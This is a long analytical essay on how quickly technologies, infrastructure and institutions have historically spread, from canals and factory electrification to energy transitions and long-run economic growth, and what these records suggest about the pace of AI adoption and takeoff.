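American canals fit the curve well. Grübler estimates a turnover time of 31 years, a midpoint in 1835 and a final extent of about 4,000 miles, which makes b about 0.142. On this curve the network reaches 1% of its final length in 1803, 10% in about 1820, 90% in about 1850 and 99% in 1867. Early on it grows by about 15% a year. At the midpoint it grows by only about 7% a year but adds the most canal, about 140 miles a year. The real network reached its greatest length, 4,053 miles, in 1851. It then shrank quickly as railways took its traffic, so it did not follow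 the last part of the curve.

A logistic curve describes a finished transition much better than it forecasts one, because early data contain little information about the final extent. Suppose the canal network had been growing toward a final length of 40,000 miles, with the same steepness and a midpoint 16 years later. In 1820 it would have been about 490 miles long instead of 430, a difference few observers would have noticed. By 1850 it would have been about 19,000 miles instead of 3,600. Anyone who fits an S-shaped curve to the early years of AI has the same problem.

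### How long transport networks took

The turnover time for American railways was 55 years, and for surfaced roads 64 years. At their greatest length, the railways were roughly ten times as long as the canals and the surfaced roads roughly a hundred times as long, so turnover times grew much less than the networks did. The figures come from *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures* (Grübler, 1990), a history of transport in several countries.

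Cars replaced horses much faster, with a turnover time of only 12 years. Grübler attributes this to the lifespans of working horses and cars, which owners had to replace about every ten to twelve years anyway. But the 12 years cover only the replacement of horses, which Americans completed in the 1930s. After that, they kept buying cars for new purposes, such as commuting from suburbs that the car had made possible.

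Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, arrange a set of transport changes by complexity (the first name is the same Grübler, without the umlaut). They compare the United States with the Soviet Union:

| Change | Turnover time, United States | Turnover time, Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing track | 12 years | 13 years |
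| Upgrading existing track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building a railway network | 54 years | 37 years, then 44 in a second wave |
| Growth of all transport networks together | 80 years | 80 years |

The times are similar even though the two countries had very different political and economic systems. This suggests that the time taken depends more on how many things have to change together than on who directs the change, much as in the models of designs with interdependent parts.

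The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one sector and one or two cases per row. It also covers different kinds of track upgrade, since the Americans installed treated ties under the rails and the Soviets electrified the lines. The 80-year figure is partly a result of adding together canals, railways and roads, which grew fastest about half a century apart, so their total grew over a longer period than any one of them.

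Grübler also assembled two much broader samples, of 117 and 265 American cases, which included social as well as technological changes. Turnover times ranged from a few years to two or three centuries and averaged between 40 and 60 years, but the most common were between 15 and 30 years. The samples contain few short-lived changes such as clothing fashions, and including more of them would have lowered the average.

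Society as a whole seemed to be changing faster over time. Grübler thought this could be because more technologies were spreading at once, not because each one was spreading faster. His data end before most of the internet's spread, so they can't show whether software has spread faster than earlier technologies.

### Ten fast energy transitions

Many energy historians believe that societies take decades or centuries to change their main sources of energy. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool questioned this. Sovacool (2016), in *How long will it take?*, set the mainstream view against evidence of quicker change, and Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, describes ten fast cases:

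| Place | Change | Years from 1% to 25% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Cars that run on petrol or ethanol | 1 |
| Kuwait | Oil | 2 |
| Indonesia | Gas stoves | 3 |
| Denmark | Combined heat and power plants | 3 |
| Sweden | Energy-efficient lighting equipment | 7 |
| China | Improved cooking stoves | 8 |
| Netherlands | Natural gas | 10 |
| France | Nuclear electricity | 11 |
| Ontario | Closing coal plants (from 25% to zero) | 11 |
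| United States | Air conditioning | 16 |

Grubler and colleagues replied that these cases were not comparable with the slow ones. They objected, among other things, that Sovacool stopped counting at 25% of the market, whereas the historical studies of slow transitions went up to 50%. They estimated that this had halved his figures. They left out Brazil and Kuwait, doubled the remaining figures from 3–16 years to 6–32, and compared them with 47–69 years for energy transitions in twentieth-century Western Europe.

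Doubling is too large a correction if the transitions followed a logistic curve, as Grubler and colleagues assume. On a logistic curve with growth rate b, going from 1% to 50% takes only 31% longer than going from 1% to 25% (ln 99 / b years compared with ln 33 / b). The corrected range is about 4 to 21 years. The choice of threshold therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the fast and slow cases.

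Their complaint about Brazil is stronger. Sovacool measured the new type of car's share of annual sales, but the state of the energy system depends on all the cars on the road. The new type made up 90% of sales in 2009. In 2010 it made up only 40% of registered cars, and Brazilian ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport.

Catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, spread much faster among new cars than among all cars on the road. When American regulations required them, their share of new cars went from almost nothing to 100% in less than a year. But it took ten years for 80% of all cars on the road to have one, and twenty years for 98%. If every car lasted exactly 12 years and sales were steady, one-twelfth of the fleet would have converters after a year and ten-twelfths, or 83%, after ten, which is close to the actual 80%. The last few percent took longer because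 some cars last much longer than 12 years.

Grübler and colleagues also objected that most of Sovacool's cases involved replacing one well-tested technology with another, in a small market, with little need to change anything around it. Indonesia, for example, gave households free stoves and subsidised the gas, and Denmark already had pipes that carried heat from central plants to homes. Countries that adopt a technology late can also copy the pioneers, so they move faster, although they often end up using less of it. America began adopting cars rapidly in about 1910 and reached almost 600 per thousand people, while Japan started in the 1950s and had about 300 when Grübler compared them.

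France and the Netherlands are stronger examples of fast replacement, because each changed a large physical system within about a decade. After the oil crisis, France built 56 nuclear reactors between 1974 and 1989, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from 10% in 1978 to almost 40% in 1982. In the Netherlands, natural gas grew from 5% of the country's energy supply at the end of 1965 to 50% in 1971, and the government shut down coal mining that employed some 75,000 people. Both countries had unusual advantages. France had a single state-owned utility that used standard designs, and the Netherlands had just found a giant gas field.

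Sovacool accepted that how fast a transition appears often depends on what one measures and when one starts. By one account, oil took about 80 years to reach a quarter of the American market. But nearly all of that growth came between 1900 and 1925, when its share rose from 2.4% to 24%. In *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, a later reply to critics, Sovacool and Geels (2016) asked researchers to separate the speeds of different parts of an energy system. *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions* (Sovacool, Geels and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that several such transitions are now speeding up.

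By the end, the two sides disagreed more about which cases are a fair guide to replacing the world's energy system than about the facts. Neither disputes that a proven technology can spread within about ten years when it fits the existing system.

### The years before a technology takes off

Sovacool's measurements begin when a technology has 1% of the market, so they leave out the formative phase, the early period of testing and adaptation before a technology spreads widely. Grubler and colleagues report that Bento and Wilson measured this phase for 16 energy technologies, counting from the first two consecutive years of commercial use until 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. The phase lasted 22 years on average.

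Inventions usually take years to reach commercial use. The first controlled nuclear chain reaction took place in Chicago in 1942, and the first American commercial nuclear power station opened 16 years later at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Grübler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations in which the usual gap between invention and first commercial use was 15 to 40 years.

A new technology can grow very fast in percentage terms in its early years and still matter little. Grubler and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that new energy technologies grow by about 26% a year for two decades, a hundredfold increase, before they supply 1% of the world's energy. After that, their growth slows.

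Three technologies in the sample had unusually short formative phases: fluid catalytic cracking, nuclear power and jet aircraft. All three emerged around the Second World War, when military buyers wanted results urgently and cared little about price, and companies shared their patents and designs. Grubler and colleagues take this as a sign that extreme demand can shorten the formative phase. But these are only three cases, and wartime governments may have chosen to push technologies that were already nearly ready.

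The cost and benefit of adopting a technology also affect how fast it spreads after the formative phase. Among the industrial innovations that Grubler and colleagues review, the turnover time was two years for tin cans in American brewing and 52 years for one type of weaving equipment in British textile mills. Investment size, expected profit and industry together explained most such differences. In one sample, doubling the upfront cost slowed adoption about as much as a 2.3-fold rise in profitability sped it up.

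### AI models run on existing networks

A new AI model is like a new locomotive on existing track. It reaches people through phones, computers and internet connections they already have, and trying it usually costs little. Judging by the historical cases, it should spread quickly wherever it is clearly useful.

A better AI model could spread faster than any locomotive or car, because the old models don't have to wear out first. A company that runs its model on its own servers can move all its customers to a better one at once, whereas car makers had to wait a decade for old cars to be scrapped. The delay between releasing a model and using it can then be close to zero for any task that people already give to AI. Bringing AI into new tasks may take much longer, since employers often have to change their working practices first.

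The data centres that run AI models take years to build, and their power supply can take longer. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's World Energy Outlook 2026 projects they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about 75% of the increase.

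That projection implies growth of about 16% a year, close to the early growth of American canals. If data centres follow a logistic curve and are still far below their final extent, this would mean a turnover time of about 30 years, or less if they are further along. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030, which would imply a turnover time of at most 20 years. These are rough conversions of forecasts, and nobody knows the final extent. But they suggest that AI's physical infrastructure is growing at a pace that earlier infrastructure also reached, and much more slowly than measures of AI performance.

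Some parts of the build-out are far quicker. Asianet Newsable reports that the agency tracked 93 purpose-built AI data centres whose potential capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. They should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete. Even such rapid construction raises the total slowly because the existing stock is so large. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the world already has 120 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, and the agency expects developers to add another 120 by the end of the decade.

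### Whether money can speed up construction

Spending on AI has some of the urgency of wartime demand. The IEA reports that five technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. This spending, most of which goes on data centres, now exceeds global investment in oil and natural gas production (IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI*, 2026).

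Yet the same presentation's forecast of electricity demand in 2030 is close to the agency's 2025 forecast, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. The extra spending has apparently not produced a similar increase in expected capacity. Some of it may have gone on more expensive equipment, or on chips that do more work with the same electricity, so the comparison doesn't measure how much computing power the money bought. But it does suggest that some steps in construction respond slowly to spending.

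Building the power lines and substations for a data centre can take longer than building the data centre itself. *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an Italian news article in Panorama, reports that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while a high-voltage line or a substation takes about twice as long. Plans to expand a whole grid can take 10 to 15 years. Delivery times for large transformers have risen from 6 to 12 months to 24 to 48 months. Tom's Hardware reports a wider gap between transmission projects and renewable power plants. The plants take one to five years, and transmission projects take three to five times as long.

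In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the local grids can support at their peak, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects that developers will not build them all. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres.

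Developers and grid operators have ways to avoid some of the wait. The IEA estimates that better equipment on existing grids and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 of those 2,500 gigawatts. This would upgrade an existing network. For railway track, such an upgrade took about 26 years, much less than building a network from scratch. Data centres can also generate their own power. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA estimate that 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas-fired generators could be supplying data centres on site by 2030, an eighth to a quarter of the capacity that developers expect to add. But orders for gas turbines for data centres rose by 70% in 2025, and turbines are now scarce too.

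### What the delays mean for AI capabilities

Slow construction limits how many people can use AI heavily, and it could also slow the improvement of the models. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power accounted for most of the performance of the best language models they studied. The computing power used to train notable models has been growing about 4.1-fold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 1,200. The IEA expects the electricity used by AI data centres to grow only threefold over the same five years.

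Training can grow faster than the electricity supply for a while, because chips can become more energy-efficient and developers can train for longer or give a single model a larger share of their data centres. None of these can easily make up a 400-fold difference, and a model's share can't exceed 100%. Unless chip efficiency improves much faster than the electricity supply grows, training budgets will have to grow more slowly than they have in recent years.

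The history of infrastructure gives much less reason to expect slow progress in algorithms. A method that halves the computation needed to train a model can run in an existing data centre, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a new power line. Construction could still slow research on methods that, like the Transformer, show most of their value only in large training runs.

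## Records of change in institutions and working practices

Laws and working practices can spread as slowly as canals and railways, although they need far less construction. Grübler, citing a 1936 article by Earl Pemberton, dates the first American law making school attendance compulsory to 1847 and says the last state followed in 1927, eighty years later. (Other histories usually give 1852, in Massachusetts, and 1918, in Mississippi.) Postage stamps were a less sensitive matter than compulsory schooling, but after Britain introduced them in 1840, a sample of 37 independent states in Europe and the Americas still took nearly fifty years to follow.

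These spans run from the first adopter to the last, so they are longer than turnover times, which cover only the rise from 10% to 90%. If the schooling laws followed a logistic curve, their turnover time was around 40 years, somewhat longer than the 31 years for American canals. The spans also reflect how long dozens of legislatures took to act. A single legislature can pass an attendance law in one session, though it then has to find the schools and teachers.

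A country can also replace its most basic laws all at once. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2009) puts the life expectancy of a national constitution at about 19 years. A new constitution may take effect on a single day, but officials and courts can take much longer to change how they work.

### How factories switched to electricity

The best-known record of a slow change in working practices is of American factories switching from steam to electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used this switch to explain why measured productivity was growing slowly in his own time, even though computers and other inventions were spreading quickly. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the engineering in detail.

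A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

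American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The next arrangement, group drive, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so a factory could shut down one department while the others kept running. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But energy made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so this saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

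The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Once the shafts were gone, manufacturers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer had to travel back and forth. Cranes could pass overhead, and buildings could be lighter because the roof no longer carried heavy machinery. A manager could rearrange one department without stopping the rest. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker, summarising manufacturers' reports to technical societies, said that output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those manufacturers were enthusiastic early users, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

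Electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and about 78% in 1929. Fitting a logistic curve to the 1909 and 1929 figures gives a turnover time of about 37 years.

David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) attributes much of the delay to old factories that still worked. A manufacturer could cheaply add a motor to an old building, but the large gains required a new layout and often a new building, and it didn't pay to scrap a working plant to get them. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914–17, when regional utilities with large power stations cut their prices. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* reports that motors running on purchased electricity overtook those running on a factory's own generators between 1914 and 1919.

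Engineers also needed time to learn how electric motors could be useful. In the early 1890s, many thought of electricity as a convenient way to bring power to a factory from a distant river or coal depot. Most advised against giving small machines their own motors, partly because separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a single shared one. Group drive, in which one motor powers several machines, still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

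The effect on productivity was small for decades and then suddenly large. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause that affected nearly all of manufacturing.

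Higher wages were another such cause. The First World War and then the laws of 1920 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave employers a strong reason to reorganise their factories, and David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and higher wages together. They found that output per unit of capital tended to rise more in industries that electrified more. But the timing alone isn't enough to tell how much of the surge electricity would have produced without the change in wages.

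Slow adoption therefore doesn't guarantee gradual effects. Someone measuring the contribution of electric motors in 1915 would have found little, and could easily have concluded that their importance was exaggerated.

Countries that started later moved faster. Britain set up a national electricity board in 1926, built most of its grid between 1929 and 1933, and had electrified its factories about as fully as the United States by the end of the 1930s. Japan's switch to electric power was more complete than America's by 1930. Many small Japanese workshops had never been able to afford steam engines, so they went directly from hand work to small electric motors, with no older equipment to write off.

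In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) argued that computers were following a similar course to electricity. A new general-purpose technology needs new skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits of mind, which typically take decades to put in place. He recognised two other explanations for slow productivity growth: official statistics might be missing the gains, or enthusiasts might have oversold computers. The history of electricity makes David's explanation plausible, but one earlier case can't rule out the other two.

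### Adoption lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used a much larger dataset, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Records of first use are often missing, so the economists inferred the lags from the later growth in each technology's use. In their model, use rises steeply at first, because each new version of a technology adds a lot when there are few others, and then the curve gradually straightens. They inferred when adoption began from the curve's shape, so the estimates depend on the model. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) obtained precise and plausible results for only two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology.

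That version gives an average lag of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any single case. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, and differences between countries explained 18%. Knowing which past technologies AI resembles would therefore help more in forecasting how quickly it will spread than knowing the typical lag.

Newer technologies have also spread faster. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, including recent digital ones. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because nobody could yet have observed a 50-year lag for a technology invented in 2005. Older data suggest that at least some of the acceleration is real.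 Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

A country can adopt a technology after a short lag and still use it very little. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. A few telephones in a capital city count as adoption, but most of the economic effect comes later, when people use telephones throughout the country.

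### Why short intervals make change look fast

Comparisons between fast and slow systems can go wrong if the measurements cover different lengths of time. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, found this problem when he tested the common belief that culture changes faster than biology. He collected 573 rates of change in human artefacts, such as the thickness of pots and the length of arrowheads and houses, and compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. He measured both in darwins:

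rate = (ln x2 − ln x1) / Δt

Here x1 and x2 are a feature's average size at the start and the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. The logarithms measure proportional change, so a pot can be compared with a finch's beak.

In both groups, rates were lower over longer intervals (Δt). For artefacts, the typical rate was proportional to Δt^(−0.6). Total change on a logarithmic scale is the rate times Δt, so it was proportional to Δt^0.4. An interval a thousand times as long contained about 16 times as much change.

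| Interval | Typical change in artefacts | Typical change in animals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% |

Culture changes faster than biology over equal intervals, by a factor of about 1.5 over one year and nearly 6 over a thousand. But extrapolating from a short interval gives absurd results. A pot wall that started 5 millimetres thick and thickened by 2.2% every year would exceed the Earth's diameter after a thousand years.

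The pattern arises partly because changes reverse. Potters may make thicker walls in one decade and thinner ones in the next, so the two changes count in full when measured separately but largely cancel out over twenty years. Features also reach practical limits, since a pot has to be light enough to lift. After that the feature hardly changes, so the measured rate falls as the interval gets longer.

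The same effect appears in American manufacturing. Total factor productivity grew by 5.3% a year in the 1920s, but by only 2.5% a year from 1909 to 1937, because the longer period also includes a decade of almost no growth and another in which growth was slower than in the 1920s. An estimate of how quickly institutions adapt could therefore differ by a factor of about two depending on the period chosen.

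*An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* points out that when change keeps going in one direction, the measured rate is stable whatever the interval. Computer chips have improved for decades with few reversals, whereas potters were not trying to make pots thicker every year. Perreault's exponent is therefore not a suitable correction for rates of technological improvement.

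His warning still applies to comparisons between AI and institutions. Most measurements of modern AI cover only a few years, often chosen because progress was remarkable, while records of laws and economies cover a century or more, so some of the difference in speed could come from the choice of interval. A fairer comparison would set AI's fastest five years against the fastest five years of other systems, or use a longer record of AI once one exists.

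*Game-Changing Innovations* notes that a gradual cultural change may leave so few traces that it looks sudden to archaeologists. An institution that changed gradually can likewise seem to have changed suddenly if a century of its records is missing.

### Institutions that changed quickly

Some institutions have changed within months or a few years. In 1147, the monastery of Savigny and all its daughter houses joined the Cistercian order at once. Britain cut working hours across the country in 1919. Tighter American emission limits led carmakers to fit catalytic converters to most new cars within about a year.

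In each of these cases, one decision bound many people, and they already knew what they had to do. Nobody had to invent a new kind of monastery or experiment to learn how to work a shorter day, and British engineers had working examples abroad when they built the national grid. Factory owners in 1900 had no such examples, because nobody yet knew the best way to lay out an electrified factory. After Henry Ford developed the moving assembly line, he shared the details, and other manufacturers adopted it rapidly in the 1920s.

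Change can spread quickly without a central authority. In 1830, rural labourers in England began destroying the threshing machines that threatened their work, in what became known as the Captain Swing movement. Grübler fitted a logistic curve to about 250 attacks and found a turnover time of 13 days. The attackers needed little equipment or training, and news of the attacks travelled quickly through existing social ties.

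These few cases were chosen because they were fast, so they can't show how common fast change is. They do suggest where AI might spread quickly. A company can tell all its employees to use an AI model tomorrow, but if nobody knows how best to organise the work around it, the company is in much the same position as factory owners in 1900, who could buy electric motors but didn't yet know how best to organise a factory around them.

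### The dispute over "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They object to picturing AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They think people and organisations can change only so fast, and that safety concerns slow adoption further in many important fields. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compared AI's effect on cognitive work to the earlier transformation of mechanical work, and expected the change to take decades.

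The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to automate AI research, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people adopt useful AI informally, without waiting for their institutions, and that AI progress has no strict speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared their view with the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, and explained why a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

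The number of people who use AI supports the AI Futures Project's claim about informal adoption. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in a month, while the telegraph took decades to spread around the world. ChatGPT has an advantage in this comparison because it could use existing networks, while telegraph companies had to lay cables.

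The number of weekly AI users is a poor measure of how much work has changed, because it counts someone who asks for a recipe on Sunday the same as someone who uses AI all day. Even heavy use at work may resemble the way factories first adopted electric motors, when they replaced the steam engine and left everything else in place. Suppose a company takes twenty working days to produce a report, two of which are spent drafting. If AI reduces the drafting to an hour, the report still takes more than eighteen days, because the other steps haven't changed. To save much more, the company would have to decide which meetings and approvals it can do without, and who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake.

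Individuals have taken up AI much faster than earlier generations took up the telegraph or electricity, but this doesn't show that organisations are redesigning their work equally fast. Better evidence would be how many firms have removed steps from their work or moved decisions to AI, and how much more they produce as a result.

More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) distinguish the speed of AI's progress from the speed of its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still hold that human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. The post, which introduces their new research organisation, presents this as a thesis and does not measure how strong the bottlenecks are.

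Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, while others reply that AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply but ask whether trials themselves could become faster, for example by doing more testing in computer simulations. The history of factories supports asking whether a bottleneck can be changed, because the ceiling shafts severely limited what electricity could do until manufacturers removed them.

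Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether AI will be more like a tool or a worker. A company has to redesign its work to get the most from a new kind of motor, but it can hire a capable person without redesigning much. An AI that could learn a job from colleagues and take responsibility for whole projects might fit into existing organisations as easily as a new employee. Unlike a motor, it might also help plan the reorganisation. New companies could build their work around AI from the start, as Japanese workshops did with electricity, and take business from older companies that change slowly.

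The historical lags are therefore a weaker guide to AI as it becomes more general. They still matter because some delays have little to do with how capable the worker is. A more capable AI would not shorten a trial's two-year follow-up of patients, and a legislature may refuse to let AI make certain decisions however good its record. Rapid improvement could also delay some reorganisation, since a company may hesitate to redesign its work around a model that will soon be out of date.

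### When slow institutions could slow AI itself

Evidence from laws and workplaces is mainly about how soon AI will affect society. It bears on how fast AI improves only where developers depend on institutions they don't control. For example, training needs electricity from power grids, and some knowledge can come only from outside organisations. A developer who wants AI to get better at treating patients may need permission to use hospital records, and may then have to wait months or years to learn which treatments worked.

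Programming and mathematics depend much less on feedback from outsiders, because a computer can often check the answer within seconds. Kapoor and colleagues see rapid progress on tasks that are easy to check, and a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. If general intelligence requires practice at open-ended work, and the useful feedback comes from hospitals, courts and businesses, slow institutions could hold back AI's capabilities as well as their effects. The extent would depend on how well AI can transfer skills from tasks with quick feedback to tasks without it.

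Like other organisations, AI developers may have to change their working practices to benefit from their own models. But national averages are a poor guide to how long that takes the company that makes a technology. By early 1892, General Electric was using 43 electric motors to drive the machines in its own factory at Schenectady, New York. Seven years later, electricity still provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories.

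## Long-run economic growth and feedback in research

Individual technologies and institutions often take decades to change, but over thousands of years world economic growth has become much faster. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas before farming a doubling probably took many thousands of years. Researchers disagree about whether growth accelerated in a few large steps or continuously.

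### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He treated history as a series of growth modes. In each mode, output doubles at a steady pace until a faster mode takes over.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
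| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

In Hanson's fit, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry grew about 140 times as fast as farming, with a doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy has never doubled that quickly. The fitted change from farming to industry is so gradual that industry's contribution only overtakes farming's in 2020, and growth stays well below the industrial rate until then. A simpler version that adds the modes together needs four of them, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years.

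Growth since 2000 has been slower than Hanson's preferred fit implies. His formula gives a doubling time of about 13 years for the first two decades of the century, but the actual doubling took 19.

Hanson points out that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, a fast-growing part transforms everything else. The growth of scientific journals may be a sign of such a part. Their number doubled about every 15 years from 1750, at a time when world output took about a century to double. Hanson considers this weak evidence that networks of specialists caused industrial growth.

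Hanson then considered another growth mode. If the speedup over industry were similar to those between earlier modes, world output would double every one to three weeks. When this would happen is much less certain. His estimates ranged from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120, depending on what he assumed the modes have in common. Hanson expects small improvements within complex systems, but his reading of economic history allows for extremely fast change in the whole economy.

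### Continuous acceleration

In the main alternative, growth accelerates continuously instead of in steps. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that any number of people can use the same invention. A larger population therefore produces more useful ideas, and for most of history better technology in turn supported a larger population. His model predicts that the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to its size, and his tests supported this. Among societies that had no contact with each other, those that started with more people had faster technological change.

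David Roodman, in a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, applied a more general version to world output since 10,000 BC:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Suppose the growth rate of output is proportional to output raised to the power B. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's model of population. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, which means each doubling takes 2^(−0.55), or 68%, as long as the one before. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the next would take 13 years and the one after that 9. All the doublings after 2019, infinitely many of them, would fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model adds random shocks and gives a median date of 2047. He regards infinite output as impossible, but thinks the result shows that the economy could be unstable.

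Roodman's smooth model does not fit the past two centuries well. When he fitted it only to data before 1820, actual output in that year was higher than in about 95% of his simulated histories. Output was also unexpectedly high in 1870 and 1913, so the industrial revolution looks more like a step than the model allows. Growth since 1990 has been unexpectedly slow.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the ancient data are too poor to show that economic growth accelerated continuously. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he thinks the evidence fits a single transition at least as well as a long-standing trend of acceleration.

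An example from Paul Christiano, in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, shows how much the case for accelerating growth depends on a few guesses about past population. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have risen about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, which is plausible, so growth need not have sped up.

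Christiano accepted that the data for this period are unreliable, but still favoured continuous acceleration. He argued that Hanson's model fits growth since 1500 badly, even though it has more adjustable parameters, which make a good fit easier. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but noted that this needn't make an explosion less likely, since each of Hanson's modes is much faster than the last.

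### How often growth has sped up

Hanson's record contains two accelerations in two million years, or about one chance in a million per year. World output doubled about 26 times in his table, so there was one acceleration for every 13 doublings. If output doubles every 20 years, that rate implies about a 4% chance of an acceleration per decade. Two events can't support a precise estimate, but the average per year may greatly understate the chance of another acceleration now that the economy doubles within a generation.

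The record therefore partly supports both sides of the takeoff debate. People who expect rapid change can cite the two times growth became more than a hundred times faster. Hanson can reply that such accelerations are very rare, and that the gains from farming and industry did not stay with the groups that started them.

### Christiano's test for gradual change

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as a four-year doubling of world output that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. For smooth growth of the kind Roodman models, this definition requires each doubling to take at least a quarter as long as the one before. Roodman estimates that each takes 68% as long, well above that threshold.

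AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same rule to the past by checking whether output had always doubled within 4n years before it first doubled within n years. It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and there was probably another exception between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution followed the rule. Both exceptions depend on the oldest and least reliable data, so they are weak evidence that an abrupt takeoff has happened before.

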